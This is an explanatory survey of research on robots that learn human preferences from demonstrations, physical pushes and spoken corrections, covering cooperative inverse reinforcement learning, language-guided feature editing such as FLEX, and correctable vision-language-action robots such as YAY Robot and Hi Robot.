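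Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot watches someone walk on a pavement beside some grass and has to decide whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is just walking might stay on the pavement even if the grass is allowed, but someone who is teaching would step on the grass to show that it is. So if the person was only walking, a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes too confident that the grass is forbidden.

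They proved that, whenever the person and robot share the same goal, the four possible pairings have this order, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. A teaching person and a pragmatic robot
2. A teaching person and a literal robot
3. A non-teaching person and a literal robot
4. A non-teaching person and a pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a person who is teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal robot would. A literal robot does better with a teaching person than with a non-teaching one, because the teaching person improves on the other's behaviour. A literal robot is also the best partner for a non-teaching person, so a pragmatic robot would do no better with that person. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching therefore gives a result no better than missing a lesson.

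Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on paths from 60 people in the earlier experiment on showing and doing, where half the participants were trying to teach. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference could be due to chance. One reason is that only 70% of these people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still too high to explain its poor performance with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in other ways.

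These results are compatible with the pragmatic learner's success on the coloured tiles, where people chose from ten arrows and could see the learner's current estimate. In the study of paths, people planned a whole route without seeing any response. Approving and rejecting proposals is closer to choosing arrows, so there is some reason to expect the pragmatic step to help attentive commanders, though a literal robot looks safer for distracted ones.

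### A game in which only the person knows the reward

The scout game is one case of a more general problem. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game between a person and a robot. They share a reward function, but only the person knows its weights. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. At every step, both observe the situation, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The aim is a pair of policies, one for each of them, that earns the highest total reward.

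In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if nobody were learning from them. In the cooperative game, the person has a reason to teach, because a better-informed robot will get more reward for both. The robot also treats the reward as the person's. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help that person get coffee rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

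In an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to illustrate the incentive to teach, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, but the robot knows only that the two values add up to one.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
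|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

A person who acted as if working alone would make two staples, and the robot would take this as a sign that staples are worth much more and make 90 of them. By making one of each, the person earns 0.02 less at first but shows the robot that the two are nearly equal in value. In the best pair of policies, the person does this whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55. An approval can work in the same way. A commander might accept a slightly worse route so that the scouts learn something that will matter on the rest of the map.

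Finding the best pair of policies is hard because the person could follow a different rule for every possible set of weights. With four actions and ten possible goals, there are 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, to assign one action to each goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this search in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since the person knows the goal, a planner can work out the person's best action directly from each plan the robot might follow. On a cooking problem with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward, and it uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

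A person and a robot need to agree on what a signal means, and a faster computer does not solve this problem. If the person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, either matching the colours or swapping them works, as long as both use the same convention. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for the person and the robot to each learn a good policy over repeated interactions, without a central planner. The methods assume that the person also learns in the prescribed way.

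### People who make mistakes

The original game assumes a perfectly rational person. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced this assumption with the noisily rational model and tested the result in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. A person wants one of several dishes but cannot name it, so the robot has to infer the dish from what the person prepares.

In one case, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this to stop expecting salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which this kind of reasoning lets the robot identify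 the person's goal after a single step, and demonstrates it on a simple block-building task.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated kitchens with four recipes. The literal robot's partner acted as if the robot already knew the dish, while the pragmatic robot's partner took the robot's beliefs into account. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right dish:

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
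|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Teaching through actions works well when the person is fairly reliable, but it hardly helps when their choices are very noisy. These partners also behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed they would, and they always knew what the robot believed about the dish. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot observe a robot's belief directly, and they treat errors in estimating it as part of the noise.

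### Guessing what the robot believes

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier models for assuming perfect rationality and for assuming that the person knows the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues had already dropped the first assumption, as had Malik and colleagues. The newer element is a simulated person who has to estimate the robot's belief from its actions.

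This person starts with 100 guesses about how likely the robot thinks each goal is. After each exchange, the method updates each guess the way a robot with that belief would have updated it. It then gives more weight to the guesses that make the robot's latest action likely, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights. If the robot keeps fetching tomatoes, guesses in which it expects soup will gradually make up more of the set. The person can then adapt their teaching to what the robot seems to have misunderstood.

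The robot's side of the calculation is less realistic because, when the robot interprets the person's actions, it assumes that the person's estimate of its belief is exactly right. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the estimate and the belief will agree once learning has converged. Before then, when teaching matters most, the robot may misread the actions of a person who has misjudged its belief.

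They tested the method in ChefWorld and in a grid where the person and the robot collect rewards at points that the person likes or dislikes. They compared it with three others: one that assumes a perfectly rational person, one that allows mistakes but leaves out the person's estimate of the robot's belief, and one that learns without an explicit model of the person. The new method came closest to the person's true preferences in both settings. It also earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens, which had eight recipes with five ingredients and ten recipes with six.

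Each result is an average of ten runs, and no real people took part. The simulated person took the robot's actions into account only with methods that plan for both partners, so some of the advantage may have come from the simulated person being more helpful.

Li and colleagues also varied the person's reliability:

| β | Steps until the person's estimate matched the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never settled |
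| 1 | About 260 |
| 5 | About 140 |
| 10 | About 80 |

The estimates matched soonest at a β of 10, but the robot ended up less confident of the true goal than it did at a β of 5. Li and colleagues infer that very rational people produce fewer actions that teach the robot. That inference is hard to reconcile with the earlier ChefWorld results, where a perfectly rational partner taught best. Ten runs are also too few to rule out chance. The experiment does show that a person can know exactly what the robot believes and still fail to correct it.

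Real commanders would need to work out the robot's belief much sooner, since players of the scout game gave feedback only about 16 times. They may also be worse at working it out than Li and colleagues' simulated person. Like the simulated person, players who saw only proposals had to infer the robots' weights from behaviour, and they made no progress during the game. Players who read full explanations had a good idea of the weights by the halfway point, so a robot that tells people what it currently believes may be easier to teach than one that doesn't.

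## Turning spoken corrections into features and weights

When a person objects for a reason outside the robot's fixed list, as could happen with the scouts, the robot needs a new feature as well as a new weight. Speech can supply the feature because a person can name what they care about, whereas pushing the robot shows it what to change but not why.

### Learning from a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and a person pushes the arm down because they think the mug would break if it fell from that height. Many robots yield to a push but return to their planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated the push as evidence about the person's weights.

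Their robot first estimates the path the person wants. It shifts its planned path at the point of the push and bends the rest smoothly to fit. It then compares the two paths:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature value on the bent path − feature value on the planned path)

The scouts' update after an approval had a similar form. The arm immediately uses the new weights to plan the rest of its movement, so the person may not need to push again.

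Ten people tried this with a real arm that carried a cup too high, tilted it, or moved it over a laptop. They pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time than one that returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. However, they did not find it more predictable. One person said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

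A push can also teach things the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes an arm down may tilt the cup by accident. With a learning rate of 0.5 and these invented feature values, the update would be:

| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

The robot correctly learns to keep the cup low, but it also learns that tilting the cup is good. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested a simple remedy in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Here the robot would lower the weight on height and leave the weight on tilt unchanged.

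Twelve people taught an arm with both methods. When the weights on height and tilt were both wrong at the start, updating one at a time led to more accurate weights. When only the weight on height was wrong, the robot that updated one at a time was better at leaving tilt alone but worse at learning the right height. People thought this robot learned fewer wrong lessons, but they spent about as much time and force correcting it as they did with the other method.

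### When the robot lacks the feature

In these studies, the robot already had a feature for everything the person needed to correct. Suppose it has features only for path length and height, and the person pushes it sideways to keep the coffee away from a laptop. The height stays the same, but the path length rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on length rises by 0.1, so the robot learns that this person likes longer paths. If the laptop is later moved, the robot might take a detour that passes directly over it.

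In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot unable to explain a correction should ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to the far edge of the table. The robot learns the feature from these movements and then learns how much weight to give it.

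*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) found that rewards learned this way worked better in new situations than those of a neural network trained mainly on raw positions. But *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reported that a different network, which also mapped situations directly to rewards, did better than separate feature lessons when a laptop, table or cup feature was missing. A simulated person taught the robot and gave ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature when the robot used feature lessons. So teaching features separately may not always be worth the effort. A person could convey much of the same information by saying "laptop", if the robot could turn the word into a measurement.

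### Letting a language model guess the feature

A language model can suggest a missing feature even when the person says nothing. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ALGAE that shows the model the person's demonstration and the best path through the same scene under the robot's current reward function. ALGAE then asks the model for the one feature that best explains why the demonstration was better. If the person went around the laptop and the robot would have gone over it, a likely answer is distance from the laptop.

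The model then writes a short program to measure that distance, and the robot uses the noisily rational model to learn new weights from the demonstration. If the robot's new path still differs too much from the person's, ALGAE asks for another feature.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm, scoring paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When the laptop had moved since the demonstration, ALGAE scored 0.93. The score was only 0.54 when a language model suggested features from a description of the task and scene, without seeing the two paths. Such models tended to list many irrelevant features. Comparing the paths did not always help. When the cup had to stay away from a person who had moved, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as a language model that guessed both the features and the weights.

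ALGAE can also go wrong if the person wants something unusual, because its guesses come from the language model's judgments of what is sensible. And it only adds features, so it keeps any it added by mistake. A robot that adds one feature for the laptop today and another for the phone tomorrow may still have none that applies to a tablet.

### Adding, generalising and removing features

Researchers at MIT and New York University published FLEX in October 2026 in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. FLEX uses what the person says to edit the whole list of features. It can add a missing feature (ADD), generalise a narrow one (GENERALIZE) and remove an irrelevant one (MASK).

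Suppose the robot's features are distance from the goal and distance from a wooden bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX goes through these steps:

| Step | What FLEX asks the language model | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Do the current features cover the correction? If not, which one is missing? | Goal, bowl, laptop |
| GENERALIZE | What is the intent behind the correction? Which features should cover a wider class of objects as a result? | Goal, bowl, electronics |
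| MASK | For each feature in turn, does the robot need it to calculate its reward? | Goal, electronics |

In the ADD step, FLEX tells the language model not to propose a feature just because an object is present. It also tells the model that the path-scoring program will receive only the feature values, not the person's words. If the model proposes a feature, FLEX sends a second request for code to measure it.

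GENERALIZE relies on each object's text labels. The laptop is labeled "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is labeled "phone", "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Both "metal" and "electronic" apply to the two devices, but a robot using "metal" would also steer coffee around spoons. FLEX therefore determines the person's intent first. If the person wants to prevent damage from a spill, "electronic" makes more sense. The model then writes new code that measures distance from every object with that label.

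In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), Nathaniel Dennler, one of the researchers, says language models pick up the idea that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working" from what people have written online about dropping phones in water and spilling coffee on computers.

MASK queries features one at a time because the researchers found this gave more consistent answers than querying the whole list at once. In this example, it keeps the electronics feature and removes the bowl feature.

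The order of the steps matters. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no laptop feature to generalise yet. If MASK ran before GENERALIZE, it would assess features that GENERALIZE might still change. For instance, when someone who has already mentioned the laptop says "Don't spill on my phone", MASK might discard the laptop feature as irrelevant before GENERALIZE could extend it to all electronics. Other orders can produce the same list, but only by repeating the steps.

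FLEX uses a spoken correction to choose the features, then learns their weights from demonstrations. From "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot can identify distance from electronics as a feature that matters, but it still needs demonstrations of the task to learn how long a detour is worth taking. A firefighter who can only call out a warning over the radio could not provide those demonstrations.

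### How well FLEX performed

The researchers first tested FLEX in two simulated nine-by-nine grids. In one, a robot had to avoid a hot stove and kettle but could ignore a fridge. In the other, it had to avoid lava and a swamp but could ignore a meadow. They created seven kinds of faulty feature list, one for each combination of the three operations, and gave the robot a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove."

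They compared FLEX with three alternatives: ALGAE, a system that lists every plausible feature and then removes irrelevant ones, and a language model asked to rewrite the whole list in a single step. The scores again run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best:

| Fault in the feature list | FLEX | ALGAE | List and remove | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
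| Feature too narrow | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Irrelevant feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Missing and too narrow | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Missing and irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Too narrow and irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX was built to fix exactly these faults. Two of the alternatives lack the operations needed to fix most of them, so their worse results are unsurprising. The single request is a fairer comparison because it could make any change to the list. It did almost as well as FLEX in one case but scored only 0.64 when it just had to add a feature. Every system used GPT-4o, and current models are much stronger, so they might need less help from separate steps.

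The researchers also tested each operation by itself 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm to the path, at least in a small grid.

People usually correct a robot more than once, and earlier lessons can interfere with later ones. The next test therefore used sequences of five corrections to a simulated arm. This is the researchers' example for an arm carrying coffee:

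| What is on the table | What the person says | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl, which the person wrongly thinks matters | "Go near the bowl." | ADD bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | ADD laptop |
| A bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | MASK bowl |
| A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| A phone and no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | GENERALIZE laptop to electronics |

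At the fourth stage, the robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is next to it. The person sees the right behaviour and has no reason to correct it, so nobody notices that the robot hasn't learned to avoid the phone itself until someone takes the laptop away.

In other sequences, the arm had to keep a lit candle away from flammable objects or a bowling ball away from fragile ones. FLEX learned the right reward function after one or two corrections and did well at every stage, which suggests it often generalised early, before the phone appeared alone. The other systems needed more corrections, and their scores fell as they collected irrelevant features.

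Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then used FLEX, ALGAE and the list-and-remove system in turn. For each system, they watched a simulated arm's current path alongside the path they were supposed to teach, and typed a correction at each of five stages. They rated the systems on five seven-point scales, and FLEX had the highest average on all of them. Its lead over ALGAE was statistically significant for how well it did the task, understood their intent and avoided unwanted changes. Its lead over the list-and-remove system was significant only for understanding intent. Neither lead was significant for ease of use or collaboration.

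The researchers showed the arm in simulation because some of the other systems made it move erratically. They later combined the participants' typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. But no participant corrected a real robot and watched it respond.

Participants also taught preferences that the researchers had assigned, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and they could replay the correct path at any time. A firefighter can't show the robot the correct path through a building that neither has searched. Most people also share the assigned preferences, so a language model can easily predict them.

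### Using words to interpret a demonstration

FLEX needs a list of features that it can edit, while Hwang and colleagues' Masked IRL starts from raw measurements. In their handover task, 19 numbers describe the positions and angles of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. When someone demonstrates the task and says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. It should keep only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.

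The system then trains a neural network to score paths. It makes random changes to the irrelevant numbers and penalises the network if its score changes:

training error = error on the demonstrations + λ × change in score when irrelevant details change

λ sets how strongly the network must ignore those details. Suppose the person in every demonstration happened to sit to the left of the laptop. The network might otherwise learn to keep to the right of people. The penalty discourages this because moving the person should not affect the score.

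Language models make mistakes when choosing which numbers are irrelevant. Even with clear instructions, about 21% of the numbers the model marked as relevant were not. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the numbers the model marked as irrelevant, the robot learned poorly. With the penalty, the network can still use a number wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

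If the instruction is vague, a language model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person meant. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) gives the example of turning "stay close" into "stay close to the surface of the table". The suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. They reduced the share of wrongly included details from 47% to 30%, but the share of relevant details the model missed rose from 9% to 12%.

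Masked IRL's main benefit was that people had to give fewer demonstrations. A simpler network, which received the instruction as an extra input, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well. Masked IRL also chose better paths on a real robot arm, where the gap in reward between its chosen path and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than the simpler network's.

In the simulated tests, each of five features had a weight of +1, −1 or 0, so the tests checked whether the robot could learn which features mattered and in which direction, but not whether it could learn that one feature mattered three times as much as another.

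### Reusing a lesson with new objects

For new objects, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead leaves the learned reward function unchanged and determines which familiar object each new one should be treated as.

Suppose someone has taught a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the next day there is molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber on the table. A system that matches objects by name may choose the toothbrush, and one that matches them by appearance may choose the scrubber. GIFT first uses a language model to infer the purpose of the earlier demonstrations by comparing them with paths the person did not prefer. If the inferred purpose is "pack art supplies", GIFT treats the clay as a paintbrush and the other two objects as irrelevant. The robot can then use the weight it learned for the paintbrush to score a path that packs the clay.

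The right match depends on the person's purpose. If they were setting aside painting supplies, watercolours and an easel would match but the clay would not. A single demonstration with a paintbrush fits both purposes.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often it correctly predicted which of two paths a person would prefer. It improved on the next best method by 20% on tasks that involved packing a bag or filling a drawer, where the same objects could belong to several groups. It improved by 7% on simpler tasks, such as carrying a mug past water-sensitive objects.

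GIFT can also choose a purpose that is too broad or too narrow. Amin and colleagues report that the language model's answers vary unpredictably in how abstract they are, and the system has no way to withhold an answer when its uncertainty is high. A robot shown how to carry coffee around a laptop might learn to avoid laptops, or to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. A robot carrying a dry book should go around the laptop only if the first reading is right.

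FLEX's electronics feature doesn't record that coffee was the reason for it either. The arm carried the same thing throughout each sequence of corrections, so the experiments didn't show whether it would stop applying a correction when it carried something else.

### Learning how much from words

If someone tells a robot to "stay even further away from the laptop", they are asking it to put more weight on a feature it already has. FLEX would check the message only for a missing feature, find none, and leave the weight as it was unless a new demonstration changed it.

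*QuickLAP* (2025) describes a system that learns weights from words and physical corrections together. Suppose a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a parked lorry and says, "Give lorries more room." The steering shows how far the driver wants to move, but the driver could also be reacting to the kerb or the lane markings. The words identify the lorry as the reason but don't give a distance. QuickLAP uses the words to estimate how the weights should change, assigns a confidence to that estimate, and combines it with the evidence from the steering.

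In four simulated driving scenarios, QuickLAP learned a person's weights more accurately and in fewer steps than the methods it was compared with. Results were similar with a simulated robot arm. A version that used only the person's words was almost as accurate in the driving tests, so steering added little accuracy on average. Steering did make the results more consistent across scenarios, and the researchers expect it to matter more when the words are less reliable. That could well be the case in a noisy building, but a firefighter talking to a robot by radio can't also correct it by steering.

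### When a reason should generalise

Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot that learns from a push should apply the lesson to new tasks. One quick answer now is to have a language model apply it wherever common sense suggests the same reason holds. That works for coffee and electronics, but the FLEX researchers say it fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

Suppose someone tells the robot, "Keep the coffee away from that bowl. It was my grandmother's." They also own a napkin that she embroidered, and several cheap bowls that they don't mind getting dirty. The robot should learn to protect the grandmother's bowl and the napkin, but not the cheap bowls. In the FLEX experiments, the bowl's labels were "bowl", "wooden", "lightweight", "round" and "dishware", and GENERALIZE may use only listed properties. Generalizing from "bowl" would make the robot protect the cheap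 bowls too, generalizing from "dishware" would make it keep the coffee away from saucers as well, and neither would protect the napkin.

The person gave the correct reason, but the robot has no label for objects with sentimental value, so a better explanation would not help. The robot could handle the request if people could add their own labels, such as "heirloom", to particular objects. This looks feasible because FLEX already stores labels as text, but the researchers did not test it.

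A firefighter's local knowledge can contradict common sense. A language model can reasonably associate exit signs with safety, but builders may have bricked up the stairwell behind one of those signs the week before. If the firefighter says only "Don't follow that sign", the robot could ignore just that sign or conclude that exit signs are unreliable in general. Adding "because the builders bricked up that stairwell" makes the intended scope much clearer. The explanation concerns only one stairwell, so the robot should update its map instead of creating a feature for avoiding all exit signs.

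When the reason leaves the scope uncertain, the robot should consider what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the broader lesson is right. Applying it more broadly is worthwhile when

p × cost of staying too narrow > (1 − p) × cost of going too broad

Suppose the robot loses 50 points for a ruined phone and 1 point for an unnecessary detour. It should then extend the laptop lesson to phones if the chance that the person would want this is above about 2%. If an unnecessary detour would leave a victim unchecked and lose 50 points, the chance would have to be above 50%.

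Permissions need more caution. If the firefighter says "You can drive over that cable", a robot that applies this to every cable may hit a live one. If that mistake is 50 times as bad as a needless detour, the robot should extend the permission to another cable only when it is more than 98% sure that the permission applies. FLEX and GIFT do not weigh these two errors against each other. Both treat the language model's answer as final, but an unsure robot could also ask the firefighter which cables they meant.

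## Spoken corrections to robots run by large neural models

FLEX and GIFT work on a reward function with named features. A robot run by a vision-language-action model usually has no such function, so people have to teach it through words in the input, adjustments to its movements, or new training examples.

### Two levels with language in between

Many of these robots divide the work between two networks. A high-level model uses the person's request and images of the scene to produce a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the command and the latest images into movement. Every few seconds, the high-level model produces the next command from new images.

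This division helps with long tasks because a high-level model that detects a missed grasp can trigger a second attempt. Without retries, a robot that succeeds at each of ten stages 90% of the time completes all ten only about 35% of the time.

The high-level model's commands are in ordinary language, so a teacher can intervene by replacing one with their own words, and the low-level policy will act on them as if they had come from the high-level model. A person who can see the commands can also check what the robot is about to do, but, as with the bottle-opening diagram, they can't tell which priorities are behind it.

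An override works only if the low-level policy can follow the person's words. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a robot whose high-level model and low-level policy are trained separately. The low-level policy learns from correct short instructions in a dataset, but in use it receives whatever the high-level model generates, and a teacher's own wording could be even less familiar. It also receives the original request, so a teacher who replaced only the short instruction could leave it with conflicting instructions.

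### One correction, from speech to retraining

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built an early system of this kind, called YAY Robot. In one task, a two-armed robot has to put a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small zip-up bag. Suppose its gripper comes down to the right of the pen. The person says "stop" and then "move to the left", and the correction goes through three stages:

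1. The person's words temporarily replace the high-level model's command and go straight to the low-level policy, which moves the gripper left.
2. The system saves the words together with the camera images, starting two seconds before the person spoke to allow for their reaction time.
3. After collecting a batch of corrections, the researchers retrain the high-level model on these and its original training data. They leave the low-level policy unchanged.

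When the robot later sees a gripper in a similar position, the high-level model may issue "move to the left" by itself.

The low-level policy could follow such corrections because people had already demonstrated them. Operators said what they were about to do and then did it by remote control. They pressed one pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The researchers discarded the movements just before each correction so the robot would not learn to make the mistake first.

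They tested the robot on packing the bag, scooping ingredients into a bag of trail mix, and wiping sticky sweets off a plate. Each test had 20 trials. The gains are in percentage points, and the ranges cover the stages of each task:

| Task | Success before corrections | Gain with a person correcting | Gain after retraining, with nobody correcting | Corrections saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two or three items | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 | 20–45 | 2,028 |
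| Adding one, two or three ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 | 15–20 | 292 |
| Preparing and cleaning the plate | 85%, 60% | 15–25 | 15–25 | 348 |

The retrained robot recovered from more of its own mistakes. Its high-level model issued commands to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again, or to "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. The original training data had included such commands, but the model rarely used them before retraining. A fixed script of commands did up to 30 points worse than the original high-level model because it could not respond to mistakes.

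Even with a person correcting it, the robot packed all three items in at most half of its trials. Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mainly on a better low-level policy, since a good command doesn't help if the robot can't carry it out. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics research, but they came from the same group as the operators who recorded the demonstrations, so they may have known, as a newcomer would not, which phrases the robot would understand.

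Retraining also teaches the high-level model to link spoken corrections to images, but not to the reasons for them. Images are enough for "move to the left", because the camera shows where the gripper is. But if a firefighter says "Back out" because of water damage under a carpet that looks sound, the robot might learn to back out of any corridor with similar carpet. Similarly, YAY Robot's high-level model receives recent images but not the identity of the person speaking, so retraining on "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" could make one person's taste the default for everyone.

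### Keeping the reason in the prompt

A high-level model that also reads the person's request can use a reason without retraining. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, for this level. If a person asks for a vegetarian sandwich and adds "I'm allergic to pickles", the high-level model has to work out that the robot should skip the ham and the pickles, and then issue commands such as "pick up one slice of bread". It chooses a new command every second, or immediately when the person speaks. It can also answer aloud to confirm or clarify a request.

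To train it, the researchers needed examples of people making such requests. They split recordings of the robot at work into actions lasting one to three seconds, then used another model to generate something a person might have said before each action. If the robot picked up a KitKat, for example, this second model could generate "Can you get me something sweet?"

Hi Robot was tested on clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted both the request and the scene. Hi Robot's share of correct commands was on average over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, which issued commands to the same low-level policy. GPT-4o often misidentified objects or tried to pick something up while the gripper was full. It is much weaker than current models, so the gap might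 be smaller today.

Two other comparisons help explain the result. A version trained without the invented requests tended to follow the images and ignore what the person wanted, such as by adding pickles after someone had said not to. A single network trained on the same requests, without a separate high-level model, often went back to clearing everything off the table when someone had asked it to clear only the yellowish things.

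In Hi Robot, the low-level policy worked almost flawlessly when an expert typed the commands. In YAY Robot, many failures remained even when a person gave the commands. The tasks differ, but the main difficulty in Hi Robot was choosing the right command, and a teacher's explanation can help most with that choice.

People could also interrupt Hi Robot. If it picked up a bowl and someone said "that's not trash", it put the bowl back. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the person could signal the robot to return to its earlier task. The experiments did not test whether the robot would remember at the next meal that the bowl was not trash.

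### Correcting a model without retraining it

Two papers from 2026 try to improve a trained robot model's behaviour without changing the model. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* turns a sentence such as "move left" into a small push added to the robot's own movements. In its two illustrated examples, the push lasts 0.5 and 0.2 seconds, and the robot then continues alone. This can be enough if the robot was about to miss its grasp but can already do the rest of the task.

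In the paper, a correction's net gain is the number of failures it fixes minus the number of successes it spoils. For example, if a robot fails 40 of 100 attempts, and a correction fixes 15 of those failures but spoils 5 of the 60 successes, the net gain is 10. Counting only the fixed failures would overstate the correction's benefit.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a separate model to word the robot's instructions. A vision-language model first describes what the robot is doing, and the method then searches for instructions close to that description that work better than repeating the original. The separate model learns to produce such instructions, and a final calibration step stops it from changing the original unnecessarily in unfamiliar scenes.

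This matters to teachers because two sentences that mean the same thing to a person can make a robot move differently. A similar model might one day rephrase a firefighter's words for the low-level policy. It would have to preserve their meaning as well as improve the movement, since wording that gets the robot to the stairwell faster may leave out the warning about the floor.

### How long a correction lasts

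Like a change to a play, a correction such as "Stay back from the door" does not specify how long it should last. The design of the robot often decides:

| Where the correction goes | When it stops applying | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current command or movement | When the robot takes its next action | The person has to repeat it |
| The prompt or a stored note | When someone removes it or the task ends | The robot ignores it, or keeps following it after the danger has passed |
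| The network's parameters | When further training changes them | The robot applies it to the wrong situations, and nobody can easily find or remove it |

Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers often call them weights, but a single parameter does not represent a priority the way a weight in a reward function does.

Correcting one action doesn't change the model, so it cannot erase an earlier lesson. It can still spoil the current attempt, which the count in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* allows for. A prompt also leaves earlier training unchanged, and a person can read and edit it. However, a sentence in the prompt may not affect what the robot does. In the Hi Robot tests, GPT-4o often lost track of the request once the robot began handling objects.

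Training can make a network worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. YAY Robot limits this by keeping the low-level policy fixed, so the robot can get worse at judging when to make particular movements but cannot lose its ability to make them. Mixing the original data with the corrections during training also limits forgetting. Success rose at every stage of the corrected tasks, so any forgetting within those tasks did not outweigh the benefit. The tests did not cover skills that nobody had corrected.

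Mixing in old data also weakens the effect of new corrections. For bag packing, the original data had 41,517 short segments, so a single correction would make up about 0.002% of it. YAY Robot used about 2,000 corrections for that task. A firefighter who warns the robot once needs the warning to work immediately, which favours putting it in the prompt. Retraining makes more sense for mistakes that many people correct in the same way, such as a poor grasp.

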